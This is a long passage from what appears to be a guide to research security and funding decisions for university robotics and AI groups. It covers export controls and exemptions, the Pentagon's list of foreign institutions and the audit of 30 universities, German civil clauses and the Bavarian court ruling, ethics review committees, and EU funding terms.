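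Many university groups also deploy models internally, though they don't call it that. Deployment begins when a student connects a model to the group's email, code repository or robot. Even if the original developer tested the model carefully, the results may no longer apply once the group trains it further or gives it new tools. The group can start with test accounts and no internet access, and add each permission only when a task needs it.

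A funder could ask for a one-page safety case before the first trial. For the drone, the claim might be that it cannot injure anyone outside the flight hall. The evidence would be tests showing that the net holds at the drone's top speed and that the motors stop when the radio link fails, along with the name of the person who will hold the stop button.

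## Checking export controls and research security rules

A laboratory that tests a drone safely can still break export controls by emailing the drone's code to a partner abroad. The legal check also covers research security, the rules and checks meant to stop hostile foreign bodies from stealing, diverting or influencing research. Many of these rules come from funders, so a group can lose its grant for breaking them even if it needs no export licence.

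A reviewer can ask four questions in order:

1. Is the item, software or know-how on a control list?
2. If not, does a catch-all rule apply because of who will use it, or for what?
3. Does a research exemption cover the work?
4. Is any partner, student or funder on a restricted list?

### Control lists and catch-all rules

Export control lists mostly define items by technical performance. Whether a drone is listed depends on details such as how long it can fly and whether it can fly beyond the operator's sight, so the reviewer needs the specification as well as the project summary. The reviewer also needs to check each part separately, because an unlisted airframe can carry a listed camera. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list of dual-use items, and the State Department maintains a separate one for arms. EU countries share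 a list of dual-use items but issue their own export licences.

Catch-all rules cover items that are not on any control list. If a research group knows that a foreign customer wants its ordinary navigation code for a missile, the group may need a licence to export that code. The US Commerce Department names some users of concern on two lists, the Entity List and the Military End-User List.

Under US rules, giving a foreign student in an American laboratory access to controlled technology or source code counts as an export to the student's country, even if nothing leaves the United States. The reviewer should therefore ask who works in the laboratory as well as where the partners are.

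### What the research exemptions cover

Much university research is exempt from export licensing. The American exemption depends on whether the researchers are free to publish, and the European one on what the research is for.

The American export regulations issued by BIS do not cover technology or software that arises during or results from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it (section 734.8, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*). *Fundamental Research*, a page from the US national laboratory SLAC, quotes the definition of such research as research whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Applied research and military-funded research can both qualify.

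A single contract clause can therefore end the exemption. Oklahoma State University quotes the parallel rule for arms exports, under which university research no longer counts as fundamental if the researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the US government funds the work and places specific controls on who may see the results. Qu and colleagues' paper on augmented-reality glasses carries a note that it was approved for public release. In cases like this, a reviewer should ask to see the agreement.

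The exemption covers the results of research but not everything that goes into it:

| What leaves the laboratory | Does the US exemption cover it? |
|---|---|
| A navigation method that the group is free to publish | Yes |
| Code that the group intends to publish | Yes |
| Code that a sponsor can keep secret | No |
| Controlled design data that a camera maker lent the group | No |
| The drone itself, shipped to a partner abroad | No |

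If the answer is "no", the group has to go back to the control lists, but it may not need a licence. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* stresses that the exemption applies only to information. Robotics groups ship robot arms and sensors to one another, so the exemption protects them less than groups that produce only papers and code.

The EU exempts "basic scientific research", meaning research "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that official guidance suggests technology readiness levels as one way to apply this test, and that work at levels 1 and 2 is exempt in most cases. Aalto University in Finland generally treats levels 1 and 2 as basic research, decides levels 3 and 4 case by case, and treats nothing above level 4 as basic, according to its *Technology Readiness Level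 (TRL)*.

Under Aalto's rule, the camera-guided drone would need an individual decision at level 4, when it flew its indoor course, and would lose the exemption at level 5, when it was tested in the mock tunnel. An American group running the same tunnel tests could still be exempt if it was free to publish the results. The difference matters mainly for unpublished results, because the EU also exempts information that is already public.

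The levels are only a guide, and they fit the legal wording badly. At level 2, researchers propose a use for their findings, which sounds much like a practical aim. A group that relies on its level should also write down what the work is for.

### Why dual-use by design strains these rules

European governments are funding more research that is dual-use by design, partly because of the war in Ukraine. SIPRI's 2026 analysis argues that this will make export controls harder to apply.

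A funding call may use "dual-use" more loosely than export law does, asking applicants only to consider both civilian and military uses. SIPRI points out that a grant from such a call does not automatically bring a project under export control, and that a project with purely civilian aims can still produce something that needs a licence. A laboratory that relies on the call's title could therefore misjudge whether export controls apply to its work.

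The exemption is also less clear for this kind of research. A theoretical project at level 2 would normally be exempt, but a dual-use call may require the applicants to explain what an army could do with the results. SIPRI does not say whether that explanation gives the project a "specific practical aim", and asks governments to clarify this. A paragraph on military use is weak evidence of a practical aim, since researchers sometimes relabel work without changing it. But a licensing officer who has only the proposal cannot tell whether they have done so, so the applicants should ask for a ruling before they share anything.

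Spin-offs, the companies that researchers start to sell their results, are another gap. SIPRI says they can far outnumber research institutions and be much harder for the authorities to find. If a doctoral student starts a company to sell the drone, the work moves beyond basic research just as the student leaves the university, where an office would have noticed the change. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) gives research organisations guidance on internal compliance programmes, their own procedures for following export law. SIPRI finds that adoption of these programmes is still uneven and suggests separate guidance for spin-offs.

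Funding agencies could catch some of these problems, but many that now fund dual-use research used to support mainly civilian work and know little about export control. Their application forms may not cover it. SIPRI suggests adding specific questions and, where relevant, funding only organisations that have a compliance programme. Agencies could use the four questions at the start of this section, which would fit on half a page.

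Héau (2025), also at SIPRI, said that universities already had trouble applying export controls and warned that new research security rules could add to it. Most European research security measures are advisory, while export controls are law, and a busy administrator could easily treat one as a substitute for the other.

SIPRI's argument identifies places where the rules could fail, but it gives no count of missed licences or diverted technology, so it can't show how often they do. (The analysis belongs to a project on the militarisation of technology that Privacy International leads and Luminate funds.)

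### Export controls in China

A project with a Chinese partner may also need permission from China. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, broadly resembles Western export controls. The government lists controlled items, requires licences for them and can blacklist foreign importers and end users. A catch-all rule covers unlisted items if the exporter knows, or should know, that they might be used to build weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism or endanger China's national security.

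The law also covers technical data, and it applies when a Chinese person or organisation gives a controlled item to a foreign one. An engineer in Beijing who sends controlled design files to a co-author in Ohio may therefore need a licence. Since 2020, a separate catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports has included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation. "National security" is a broad ground, so a foreign partner can find it hard to predict what will need approval. The Chinese group should find out whether it needs approval before the project depends on its data.

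### The Pentagon's list of foreign institutions

The fourth question has become the hardest for groups with US military funding. Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 requires the Pentagon to list foreign institutions that it believes increase the risk that US-funded research is misappropriated. The latest version, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, was published on 23 July 2026 and includes 130 institutions. More than 80 are in China, according to *Pentagon orders 30 universities to scrutinize ties with Chinese research partners* in the state-run Global Times, and 33 are in Russia, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. The others are in Iran.

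Many of these institutions work on AI and robotics, including Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes for automation and computing. The University of Illinois told its researchers that more than 25 institutions were new, including the academy and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

Searching the list takes some care because it contains errors. Xi'an Jiaotong University appears as "Xi'an Jiatong" and Hangzhou Dianzi University as "Hangzhao", so a search for the correct English spelling finds neither. Chinese names are a useful second check, but they have errors too. The Chinese name column for the Air Force Command College contains the words for "institution code". The entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences covers "select affiliates", which leaves a reviewer unsure about the academy's many other institutes.

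Since fiscal 2026, the law has barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that a university does in collaboration with an institution on this list. The Pentagon's own policy, set out in a decision matrix for reviewing proposals (Department of War, 2026), extends the ban to 13 government lists and to equipment from anyone on them. A laboratory that plans its experiments around a listed company's robot could therefore lose Pentagon funding even if it has no foreign collaborators.

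The matrix separates ties that rule out an award from ties that call for mitigation, meaning steps to reduce the risk:

| What the review finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| A key researcher is in a "malign" foreign talent programme, for example one that pays researchers to pass on unpublished work | No award |
| The project involves collaboration with a listed body or its employees | No award |
| A key researcher received money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in the past five years | Mitigation |
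| A key researcher published with someone at a listed body in the past five years | Mitigation, but not refusal on this ground alone |
| None of these, and no other listed warning sign | No mitigation |

A senior official can waive the legal ban for a single grant on national security grounds. Studying at a listed university does not count as an affiliation, which matters for foreign students and for researchers who trained abroad.

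As the matrix is worded, reviewers use the lists in force on the day of the review. An American roboticist who wrote a paper with someone at Shanghai Jiao Tong in 2023 may therefore need mitigation now, although the university was added to the 1286 list only in July 2026. Repeating the search at every renewal is prudent.

A ban on collaboration also doesn't stop anyone from using work that is already public. China's National University of Defense Technology is on the list, and its researchers used the Brainwash café images without needing help from Stanford.

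### The order to 30 universities

In August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 academic institutions to audit their financial and research ties with bodies on the 1286 list and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture. The institutions also had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled work was exposed, and end problematic partnerships. Any that failed to comply by 31 August risked losing eligibility for federal research money.

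The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026) reports that the universities had about two weeks to comply. The Pentagon did not publish their names, but an unnamed official said they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins. Physics World notes that the Pentagon has not explained how it chose them. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says many of the 30 had appeared in its reports.

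Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped develop the first version of the list, and Spreitzer said most of the council's members had since moved away from partnerships with listed institutions. She also feared that universities would be blamed for partnerships that predated the list. That worry is reasonable, given how the matrix treats past papers.

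On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships they had identified. In *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's research chief, calls the result "30-for-30". Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions" and special praise for seven universities, including Penn State and Virginia Tech, for going beyond the minimum. Some terminations were precautionary and involved bodies not on the list.

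Every university complied, which shows that the threat worked but is much weaker evidence that research is safer. Eighty actions among 30 universities is an average of fewer than three each, and the announcement doesn't include how many were research projects, how many involved listed bodies or whether anyone had taken anything. A university facing the loss of its federal funding has good reason to drop harmless partners as well as dangerous ones. A count of the projects that ended, with a reason for each, would help outsiders tell which kind were dropped.

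### Money from watch-listed sources

Restricted bodies can also fund universities. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* (2026) found that US universities had received millions of dollars from foreign entities on US government watch lists. It also reports that the State Department is cracking down on such funding.

The government also counts foreign money by country. EdexLive's *US flags $900 million in university funding from countries of concern* reports that US universities accepted about $9 billion in foreign gifts and contracts in the year to July 2026, about $900 million of it from countries such as China and Russia. Watch lists name particular people and organisations, so a donor from one of these countries may not appear on any of them, and it is still necessary to ask what the donor wants.

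Watch lists have different effects, so a match does not necessarily make a payment illegal. Treasury sanctions generally forbid all dealings, while the 1286 list restricts Pentagon research money. The reviewer should record which list produced the match and what that list prohibits.

Failing to disclose a tie can be costly even if the tie is lawful. In August 2026, Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had not disclosed employees' affiliations with Chinese institutions on projects for NASA and the National Science Foundation.

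### Who checks 27,000 awards

The Pentagon has had far too few people to enforce its rules. According to Military Times, its inspector general found that two overseers were responsible for more than 27,000 academic research awards. To check every award once a year, each overseer would have to review about 61 a day over 220 working days, spending less than eight minutes on each.

The agencies that make the grants also review them, which adds a safeguard beyond the two overseers, but the inspector general found gaps in these reviews too. About 80 per cent of the Air Force transactions in the sample lacked documents that can reveal conflicts of interest. The Air Force and DARPA had also not carried out the required annual check of whether researchers named in progress reports were in banned talent programmes.

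Outsiders cannot easily verify these findings. The DoD Office of Inspector General's website lists *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) as classified and has no redacted version. The public account comes from reporters who obtained a declassified copy through a records request.

In *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* (January 2026), the Department of War promised automated vetting and continuous monitoring where practicable, a shared database of risk reviews and more spot checks.

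Software is good at comparing thousands of names with 13 lists, but it can produce far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose 1 per cent of the 27,000 awards, or 270, involve a serious hidden tie. A program that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would produce about 1,580 alerts, of which only 243, or 15 per cent, would be real. Two people could investigate them all if each handled three or four a day. Finding 243 real cases would be a great improvement on 61, but only if they investigate the alerts, because about 1,340 would concern awards with nothing to hide.

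In September 2025 the House committee published an investigation that used AI tools, among other methods, to find Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese partners. University representatives told Military Times that it had named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, although the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. The investigation had also treated a transistor paper by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, when the paper only cited Pentagon-funded work.

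A person can avoid both errors by reading the paper's acknowledgements. David Cattler, who led the agency that screens people for US security clearances, supports automated tools as long as human analysts judge context and intent. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who wants tighter safeguards, also thinks people must check the software's work, and says the Pentagon needs more staff who know the languages and the rules.

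In its main finding, the House Select Committee on the CCP says about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 involved collaboration with Chinese organisations, and more than 700 of those had partners linked to China's defence research and industry. Two known errors don't discredit a count that large, and the papers with defence-linked partners deserve attention.

But the total is easy to misread. Without knowing how many Pentagon-funded papers were published in those two years, we can't tell whether 1,400 is a large share. The papers all came out before the funding ban took effect in fiscal 2026, so they cannot have violated it. Publication also made the results available to everyone, including the Chinese army. The extra risk in a collaboration comes from what partners share but don't publish, such as code and practical skill, which a count of papers can't measure.

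### The China Initiative and its effect on researchers

Universities fear false matches largely because of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and aimed to prosecute economic espionage linked to China. Military Times reports that about 30 per cent of the programme's 77 cases involved academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding. In many of these cases, the rules had not required disclosure, or the partners and funding did not exist. Juries convicted few professors. The best known of those convicted was Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied to Pentagon investigators about taking part in a Chinese talent programme.

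Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities says investigators mistook co-authorship for direct contact, and old ties for current ones. A program that learns from citation and affiliation records could repeat both mistakes on a larger scale. Under the 2026 matrix, reviewers cannot refuse a grant over co-authorship alone, which partly guards against this. But the Pentagon won't disclose its screening criteria or how it weighs them, so researchers can't check whether the software follows the same rule.

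The effect on where researchers choose to work is harder to establish. Of about 100 Chinese-origin AI scholars who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at the NeurIPS conference, 87 per cent were still in the US in 2025, so the initiative did not drive out most of this small, successful group. But fewer newcomers seem to be arriving. Among NeurIPS authors who had studied in China, the share still working in China rose from about 30 per cent in 2019 to 58 per cent in 2022 and 68 per cent in 2025.

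Fear of prosecution may explain part of that rise, but these figures cannot show how much. The first and larger jump coincided with the pandemic's travel restrictions, and the share kept growing after the initiative ended. Chinese companies and universities were also offering better AI jobs.

US agencies don't know whether their current research security checks treat people fairly. *Research Security* (2026), from Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the five agencies that fund the most outside research. None had assessed whether its safeguards against discrimination work. The Pentagon had fully adopted only one of the five safeguards GAO looked for, having more than one level of review.

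China was involved in 570 (87 per cent) of 657 allegations of improper foreign influence at the National Institutes of Health. This does not prove bias, because some Chinese programmes may deliberately recruit ethnically Chinese researchers, as GAO notes. Errors in the process will still mainly affect this group.

Researchers now have somewhat better protection against a false match. Congress has required the Pentagon to notify people it suspects of knowingly dealing with listed institutions and to set up an appeals procedure, according to an AAU summary. A university or funder can offer similar protection at little cost if, before cancelling a project, it shows the researcher the record that produced the match, asks whether the tie is real and current, and has someone who reads the language check the answer.

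## Deciding whether to take the money and on what terms

Once a university knows who is paying, how the work could be misused and what the law allows, it still has to decide whether to take the money. It can refuse a whole class of funders or purposes, judge each project separately, accept money on conditions, or take anything lawful. Many universities mix these policies, for example by refusing tobacco money outright and reviewing military money case by case.

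| Policy | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a class of funder or purpose | Everyone knows the rule in advance, and no junior researcher has to argue with a sponsor | It blocks harmless projects and misses harmful ones with civilian money |
| Review each project | Reviewers look at the actual work and partners | They see only what somebody submits |
| Accept with conditions | Useful work goes ahead and the sponsor gets less control | Conditions are hard to enforce once results are public |
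| Accept all lawful money | Researchers choose for themselves, and it costs nothing to run | The law permits a good deal of research that many people would find wrong |

### Germany's civil clauses

Germany has the most experience with refusing military research. Some of its universities have adopted a civil clause, a commitment to do research only for peaceful purposes. AStA Uni Paderborn's *Civil Clause*, a student union's explainer, traces the idea to Berlin's technical university, where the Allies imposed such a rule after 1945 because its military technology department had worked for the Nazi war effort. The union counts 12 universities with a clause in 2009 and more than 70 now.

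The clauses often forbid less than their wording suggests. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986, and in 2015 the state wrote into law that research there must serve exclusively peaceful purposes. taz's *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* lists what still counted as peaceful: satellite research with military uses, a professorship endowed by the arms and space company OHB, and direct cooperation with the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. The argument for cooperating with the Bundeswehr was that a defensive army serves peace. On that reading, the clause rules out very little that the German government would ask a university to do.

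Elsewhere, universities describe their civil clauses as guidance. The Technical University of Darmstadt says its clause doesn't exclude military research in principle, according to WNOZ's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest*. Goethe University Frankfurt says its statutes could not restrict its researchers' constitutional freedom. Both are keeping their clauses, as is Geisenheim, which gives up nothing by doing so because it specialises in wine, food and gardening.

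A reviewer should therefore ask what happens when somebody proposes a project that might break the clause, because without a procedure the clause depends on each researcher's own reading of "peaceful". Darmstadt has a checklist for such cases, and in 2024 its university assembly reviewed how the clause had worked in practice before reaffirming it.

Pressure to drop the clauses has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In Deutschlandfunk's *Zivilklausel*, Jan Wörner, speaking as president of the engineering academy acatech, argues that good defence needs innovation and that almost any research, from navigation to the humanities, can have both civilian and military uses. Wörner still opposes arms-industry money in research, so someone can want to abolish the clauses and still refuse some funders.

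Several universities and states changed course in 2026:

| Place | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paderborn | On 8 July the university's senate replaced a commitment to "exclusively" civilian and peaceful purposes with a promise to contribute to a peaceful and democratic society |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | A law of 21 July lets universities adopt the aim of a peaceful, democratic and sustainable society that is secure at home and abroad |
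| Kassel | On 4 November the university announced that its senate had removed the explicit reference to civilian purposes |
| Bremen | A legal opinion in July called the state's clause unconstitutional, and two parties later announced a lawsuit |
| Mecklenburg-Vorpommern | The state government drafted a "peace clause" for its universities |

The new texts are much vaguer than the old ones. *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel*, a statement by the student parliament (Studierendenparlament) of Universität Paderborn, calls the change there abolition in practice. That is fair, since a company that makes air defences could also say it contributes to a peaceful society. The North Rhine-Westphalian wording, in GV. NRW.'s *Gesetz betreffend die Stärkung der Hochschullandschaft* (2026), is optional and could support either peace research or missile research. Even the new clause in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern expressly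 does not exclude military work, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted in MOPO's *Streit um Hochschulgesetz*.

In Kassel, students fear that their university will come to depend on arms companies such as Rheinmetall and KNDS, which employ about 4,700 people in the city, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Änderung der Grundordnung* (2026). In an October ballot, 82 per cent of those voting wanted to keep the university's civil clause, according to taz's *Zivilklauseln unter Druck*, which doesn't give the turnout. The university replied that hybrid warfare and new technology make civilian and military uses ever harder to separate. That is true of a navigation program, but not of a contract to improve a tank's gun. A clause could exclude the gun contract and leave the navigation program to a committee.

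According to WNOZ's *Zivilklausel an Uni Kassel*, the university also said that its clause had only ever been an appeal to researchers. If so, removing it changes less than either side implies. The senate had postponed its vote so that the university could work out a procedure to help researchers assess projects, and that procedure may matter more than the clause did.

In 2015, Henrike Müller proposed putting the clause into Bremen law. As the state's science senator, she later commissioned the legal opinion that found it unconstitutional. Its author, Volker Epping, is president of the university in Hannover, which received €2 million for border-control research between 2022 and 2025. That funding, which taz mentions pointedly, is a poor reason to dismiss his legal argument. The Christian Democrats (CDU) and the liberal FDP now want the state's constitutional court to strike the clause down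 as a restriction on academic freedom. Tim Sültenfuß of the Left Party argues that the clause protects academics as pressure to do military research grows, and that it would be redundant if it applied only in peacetime.

### What the Bavarian court decided

Bavaria has gone furthest against civil clauses. A state law in force since August 2024 forbids universities to limit research to civilian uses. Under the same law, universities were expected to cooperate with the Bundeswehr, and had to if the state's science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, found cooperation necessary for national security.

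About 200 claimants, including the teachers' union GEW, challenged the law through a procedure that lets anyone ask the Bavarian constitutional court to examine a state law for breaches of basic rights. The court ruled on 3 March 2026. Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Teilweise erfolgreiche Popularklage gegen Vorschriften zur Kooperation von Schulen und Hochschulen* (2026) contains the reasoning:

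| Rule for universities | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They should cooperate with the Bundeswehr | Stands | It is a general rule about universities with no specific link to defence |
| They must cooperate if the ministry finds it necessary for national security | Void | Only the federal parliament may legislate on defence |
| They may not limit research to civilian uses | Stands | The claimants did not show how it could breach a basic right, so this part of the case was inadmissible |

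GEW Bayern's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026) celebrates the ruling as a major partial success. The union defeated compulsory cooperation with the Bundeswehr, but on narrow grounds. The judges found that Bavaria had legislated on a federal matter, and that the breach of academic freedom followed from this. They did not decide whether a federal law imposing the same duty would be acceptable.

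On civil clauses, the state government had defended its law as a "ban on a ban" that lets researchers choose military work. The judges largely agreed. A researcher in Bavaria can still refuse all military projects, so in their view the ban adds to individual freedom. A university also cannot invoke its own academic freedom against its researchers. The claimants replied that a university's freedom includes setting ethical limits collectively. That is a reasonable view of what a university is, but the judges did not think it was enough to show a possible breach.

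The court did not decide whether the ban violates universities' right to govern themselves by preventing them from writing a civil clause into their statutes. Only a university or another holder of that right could bring this complaint, and none was among the claimants. The Paderborn union therefore overstates the ruling when it says the court decided that states may ban civil clauses. The ban is in force, but a Bavarian university could still contest it.

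The law is also narrower than some of its critics feared. The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) explains that the law only stops a university from preventing an invention's owner from using it for military purposes. It does not allow the military to take other people's results. The state government added that universities may still make non-military research their main focus.

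### Reviewing projects one at a time

Some German universities have turned to committees for ethics in security-relevant research as a way out of the argument over civil clauses. The committees advise on work that others could misuse to harm life, freedom, property, the environment or peace, but they don't treat every military use as misuse.

*Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) counts at least 122 such bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, the bodies reported at least 124 cases, of which nine (7 per cent) ended in outright negative advice. The advice isn't binding, so researchers still decide whether to go ahead.

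The committees review very few projects. Half of the 142 contact people answered the survey for 2022 and 2023, and their institutions had 59 committees. Eleven of those committees reported 30 projects in total, an average of about one case per committee every four years, so a chair who serves a three-year term might never see one.

The low numbers may mean that worrying research is rare, as Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude, or that researchers don't submit projects because they haven't heard of the committees. On a scale of 0 to 100, the contact people rated their committees' visibility at under 50 on average, and only half said their institution had a web page on the subject. A university could check by drawing 50 funded projects at random and having its committee read them all. If the committee found nothing to discuss, the low numbers would be reassuring.

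For the 2022–23 projects, committees cleared at least seven without conditions and 11 with them, and advised fully against two. Several decisions turned on who was paying or taking part:

- A committee rejected an energy project because it considered it plainly a collaboration on arms.
- Another advised against a project because its Chinese partners were known to work with the Chinese military.
- A third partly discouraged work on simulation software, useful for studying both fluids and semiconductors, because an American and a Chinese company with close military ties were involved.
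- An openly dual-use engineering project went to the institution's board and a federal ministry, because the funder's terms made it look like contract research.

In these cases, the committees used information that a paper's abstract would not contain. Their reviews took between a week and three months, short enough to fit between an application and a grant. The larger difficulty is maintaining expertise with so few cases. Fifteen Bavarian universities and a competence centre share one committee, which gives its members more practice. It also means that universities there can still get case-by-case advice, although Bavaria has banned civil clauses. The national body that supports these committees has a mandate until 2030, according to the science academy Leopoldina.

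### Making review a condition of the grant

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review began with a grant programme for AI research. Researchers had to complete the review before they could receive the money, which ensured that they took part. The review looks at harm to society, including misuse by others, whereas ordinary ethics boards concentrate on the people a study experiments on.

Applicants write a short statement of the risks and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from different fields reads it, sends comments and may ask for changes while the design is still easy to alter. *Ethics and society review* (2021), by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, describes the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and dual use.

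All 26 researchers who answered a survey were willing to use the review process again, and 15 of them (58 per cent) said it had influenced their project's design. Because so few people answered, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is wide, from 37 to 77 per cent. The researchers were also judging their own work, and may have been reluctant to criticise a process that controlled their next grant. A stronger test would be to give independent readers the research plans from before and after the review, without saying which was which, and ask them which carried less risk.

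The method depends on a funder willing to withhold the money. A university can withhold its own grants but has less leverage when a ministry pays a professor directly. The university could still refuse to sign the agreement until the review is finished.

### Keeping restricted work separate

At Carnegie Mellon University, which relies heavily on Pentagon money, academic departments normally do research they are free to publish. Work with restrictions on publication or participation belongs in semi-autonomous units, such as the Pentagon-sponsored Software Engineering Institute.

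This protects students. Their theses don't have to wait for a sponsor's clearance, and foreign doctoral students aren't shut out of half the department's projects. It also helps departments keep the research exemption from US export licences.

Publishable work can still be harmful. A rule that only moves secret research off campus could let the mathematics department keep working on an openly published method for guiding a missile, while a secret project to protect hospitals from hackers would have to leave. Moving a project off campus also doesn't fully separate its money from the university, since the off-campus Project Michigan also paid for professors' basic research.

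### How researchers have put pressure on universities

In 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a centre for defence and AI with an arms company. Dozens of AI researchers abroad threatened to boycott the whole university. Times Higher Education's *Will university researchers create ‘killer robots’?* (2018) reports that KAIST's president then pledged to avoid any "autonomous weapon lacking meaningful human control". The organisers called off the boycott within days.

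The KAIST boycott succeeded quickly partly because its organisers asked for so little. They wanted an assurance about one kind of weapon, which KAIST could give without closing the centre or returning any money. The pledge still allowed research on navigation, surveillance and finding targets, and outsiders had no way to check what "meaningful" human control would mean in a particular project. A boycott also depends on the target caring about its foreign colleagues, so it would have much less effect on a closed military institute.

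*Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), written for a campaign hosted by the United Nations Association – UK, lists 65 research programmes that might contribute, even indirectly, to autonomous weapons. The campaigners chose 13 institutions with Ministry of Defence money and links to arms companies, including Oxford, Cambridge, Cranfield and the Alan Turing Institute. Between July 2021 and March 2022, student fellows searched public web pages and interviewed researchers and university representatives.

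The study rates projects by risk:

| Rating | Main criterion | Example in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | The purpose is to contribute to weapons, targeting or tactics such as swarming, with money from the ministry or a military contractor | Better sensors, paid for by a defence contractor |
| Medium | Dual-use work in robotics, computing or sensors | Software for self-driving vehicles |
| Lower | No obvious military use | Rules for future autonomous technology |
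| Insufficient information | Too little is public to judge | A project with a one-sentence description |

One weakness is that the sensor project's rating seems to rest largely on who funded it, since better sensors are not in themselves a weapon or a targeting system. The "medium" category is also very broad and would cover a large part of any robotics department. The 65 is therefore a list of projects worth asking about, but it can't serve as a count of weapons projects. Griffiths and colleagues write that they are not inferring that all the projects currently contribute to such weapons. The list also doesn't describe British universities in general, because the campaigners picked institutions with military links.

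The campaigners' recommendations are more useful than their total. They want universities to adopt clear policies, assess risks, and add contract clauses against reverse engineering and harmful use. They also offered to change any rating if a university supplied more information, so a university that thinks the list is unfair can easily respond.

Hyo-sang Shin of Cranfield worked on EuroSWARM, an EU-funded project in which drones, remote-controlled cars and sensors inspected a suspicious vehicle together. Shin told Times Higher Education that none of the machines carried weapons and that the aim was to collect information, for example before troops entered an area. He conceded that the work might one day form part of an autonomous weapon, but said the same of any technology. He would probably work on weapons that reduced the danger to soldiers or civilians, but he opposes drones that fire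 without a human decision. He thinks regulation would achieve more than boycotts. The British government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them.

Stuart Parkinson of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, advises researchers in doubt to look at the funders, because with military backers "whatever you do will be sucked into that world". That prediction is too sweeping, given how much military-funded speech and vision research ended up in civilian products. Parkinson also says that automating a drone's take-off is less of a problem than automating its decision to fire. A university committee could use this distinction to accept the first kind of project and refuse the second, whoever was paying.

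### What European funders require

Public funders also attach terms. Horizon Europe requires projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. This rule concerns a project's purpose, so a group can win money for a drone that inspects mines even if an army could use the same code. But the group could not use the grant to make the drone fly through enemy jamming.

A December 2025 regulation made exceptions to this rule, mainly for start-ups backed by the European Innovation Council, the part of the programme that helps bring new technology to market. A start-up that sells to both mining companies and armies may therefore qualify for support, while the university laboratory it came from must still follow the civilian rule.

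The European Commission has proposed admitting dual-use research more widely from 2028 to 2034. According to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, it had considered both lifting the civilian restriction and creating a separate fund for dual-use projects in a 2024 white paper. A separate fund would have made it easier for a university to refuse military-related money, because it could have applied only to the civilian fund. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the Commission's proposal, so a laboratory should check the adopted text and the individual call before it assumes that dual-use work is allowed or excluded.

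The European Defence Fund pays for military research, but the 2021 law that set it up excludes lethal autonomous weapons that strike without meaningful human control, with some exceptions for defensive systems. In 2018 members of the European Parliament already wanted to bar the fund from paying for such weapons.

Governments that want closer ties between universities and the military argue that the military needs them. Bavaria's government told the court that the Bundeswehr depends on know-how and trained specialists from universities, and that Russia's invasion had made a strong army necessary again. Germany's expert commission on research and innovation makes an economic case in Universität Passau's *EFI Report 2026* (2026), recommending the use of defence money as a catalyst for innovation. Universities also have a financial reason, because a strict civil clause may keep them from getting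 grants that require a military application.

Peace groups answer that the money itself creates the problem. Laëtitia Sédou of the European Network Against Arms Trade told Times Higher Education that the EU exists partly to prevent an arms race. By then, more than 600 researchers had signed a petition against military research in the EU budget. The heads of Germany's main research funder and its science academy take a middle position. They call the new security demands understandable but warn that research must not become a political pawn.

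Neither side's general argument is enough to decide whether to accept a particular grant. A country may need air defences but not need a university's robotics group to develop them, and a landmine detector may not worsen the arms race that a university fears.

### Terms and questions

If a university accepts the money, it should get its conditions written into the agreement, because a programme officer's informal assurances no longer hold once the officer changes jobs.

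| Condition | What the agreement could provide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | The sponsor may comment within 30 days but cannot veto a paper | Researchers may still avoid results the sponsor would dislike |
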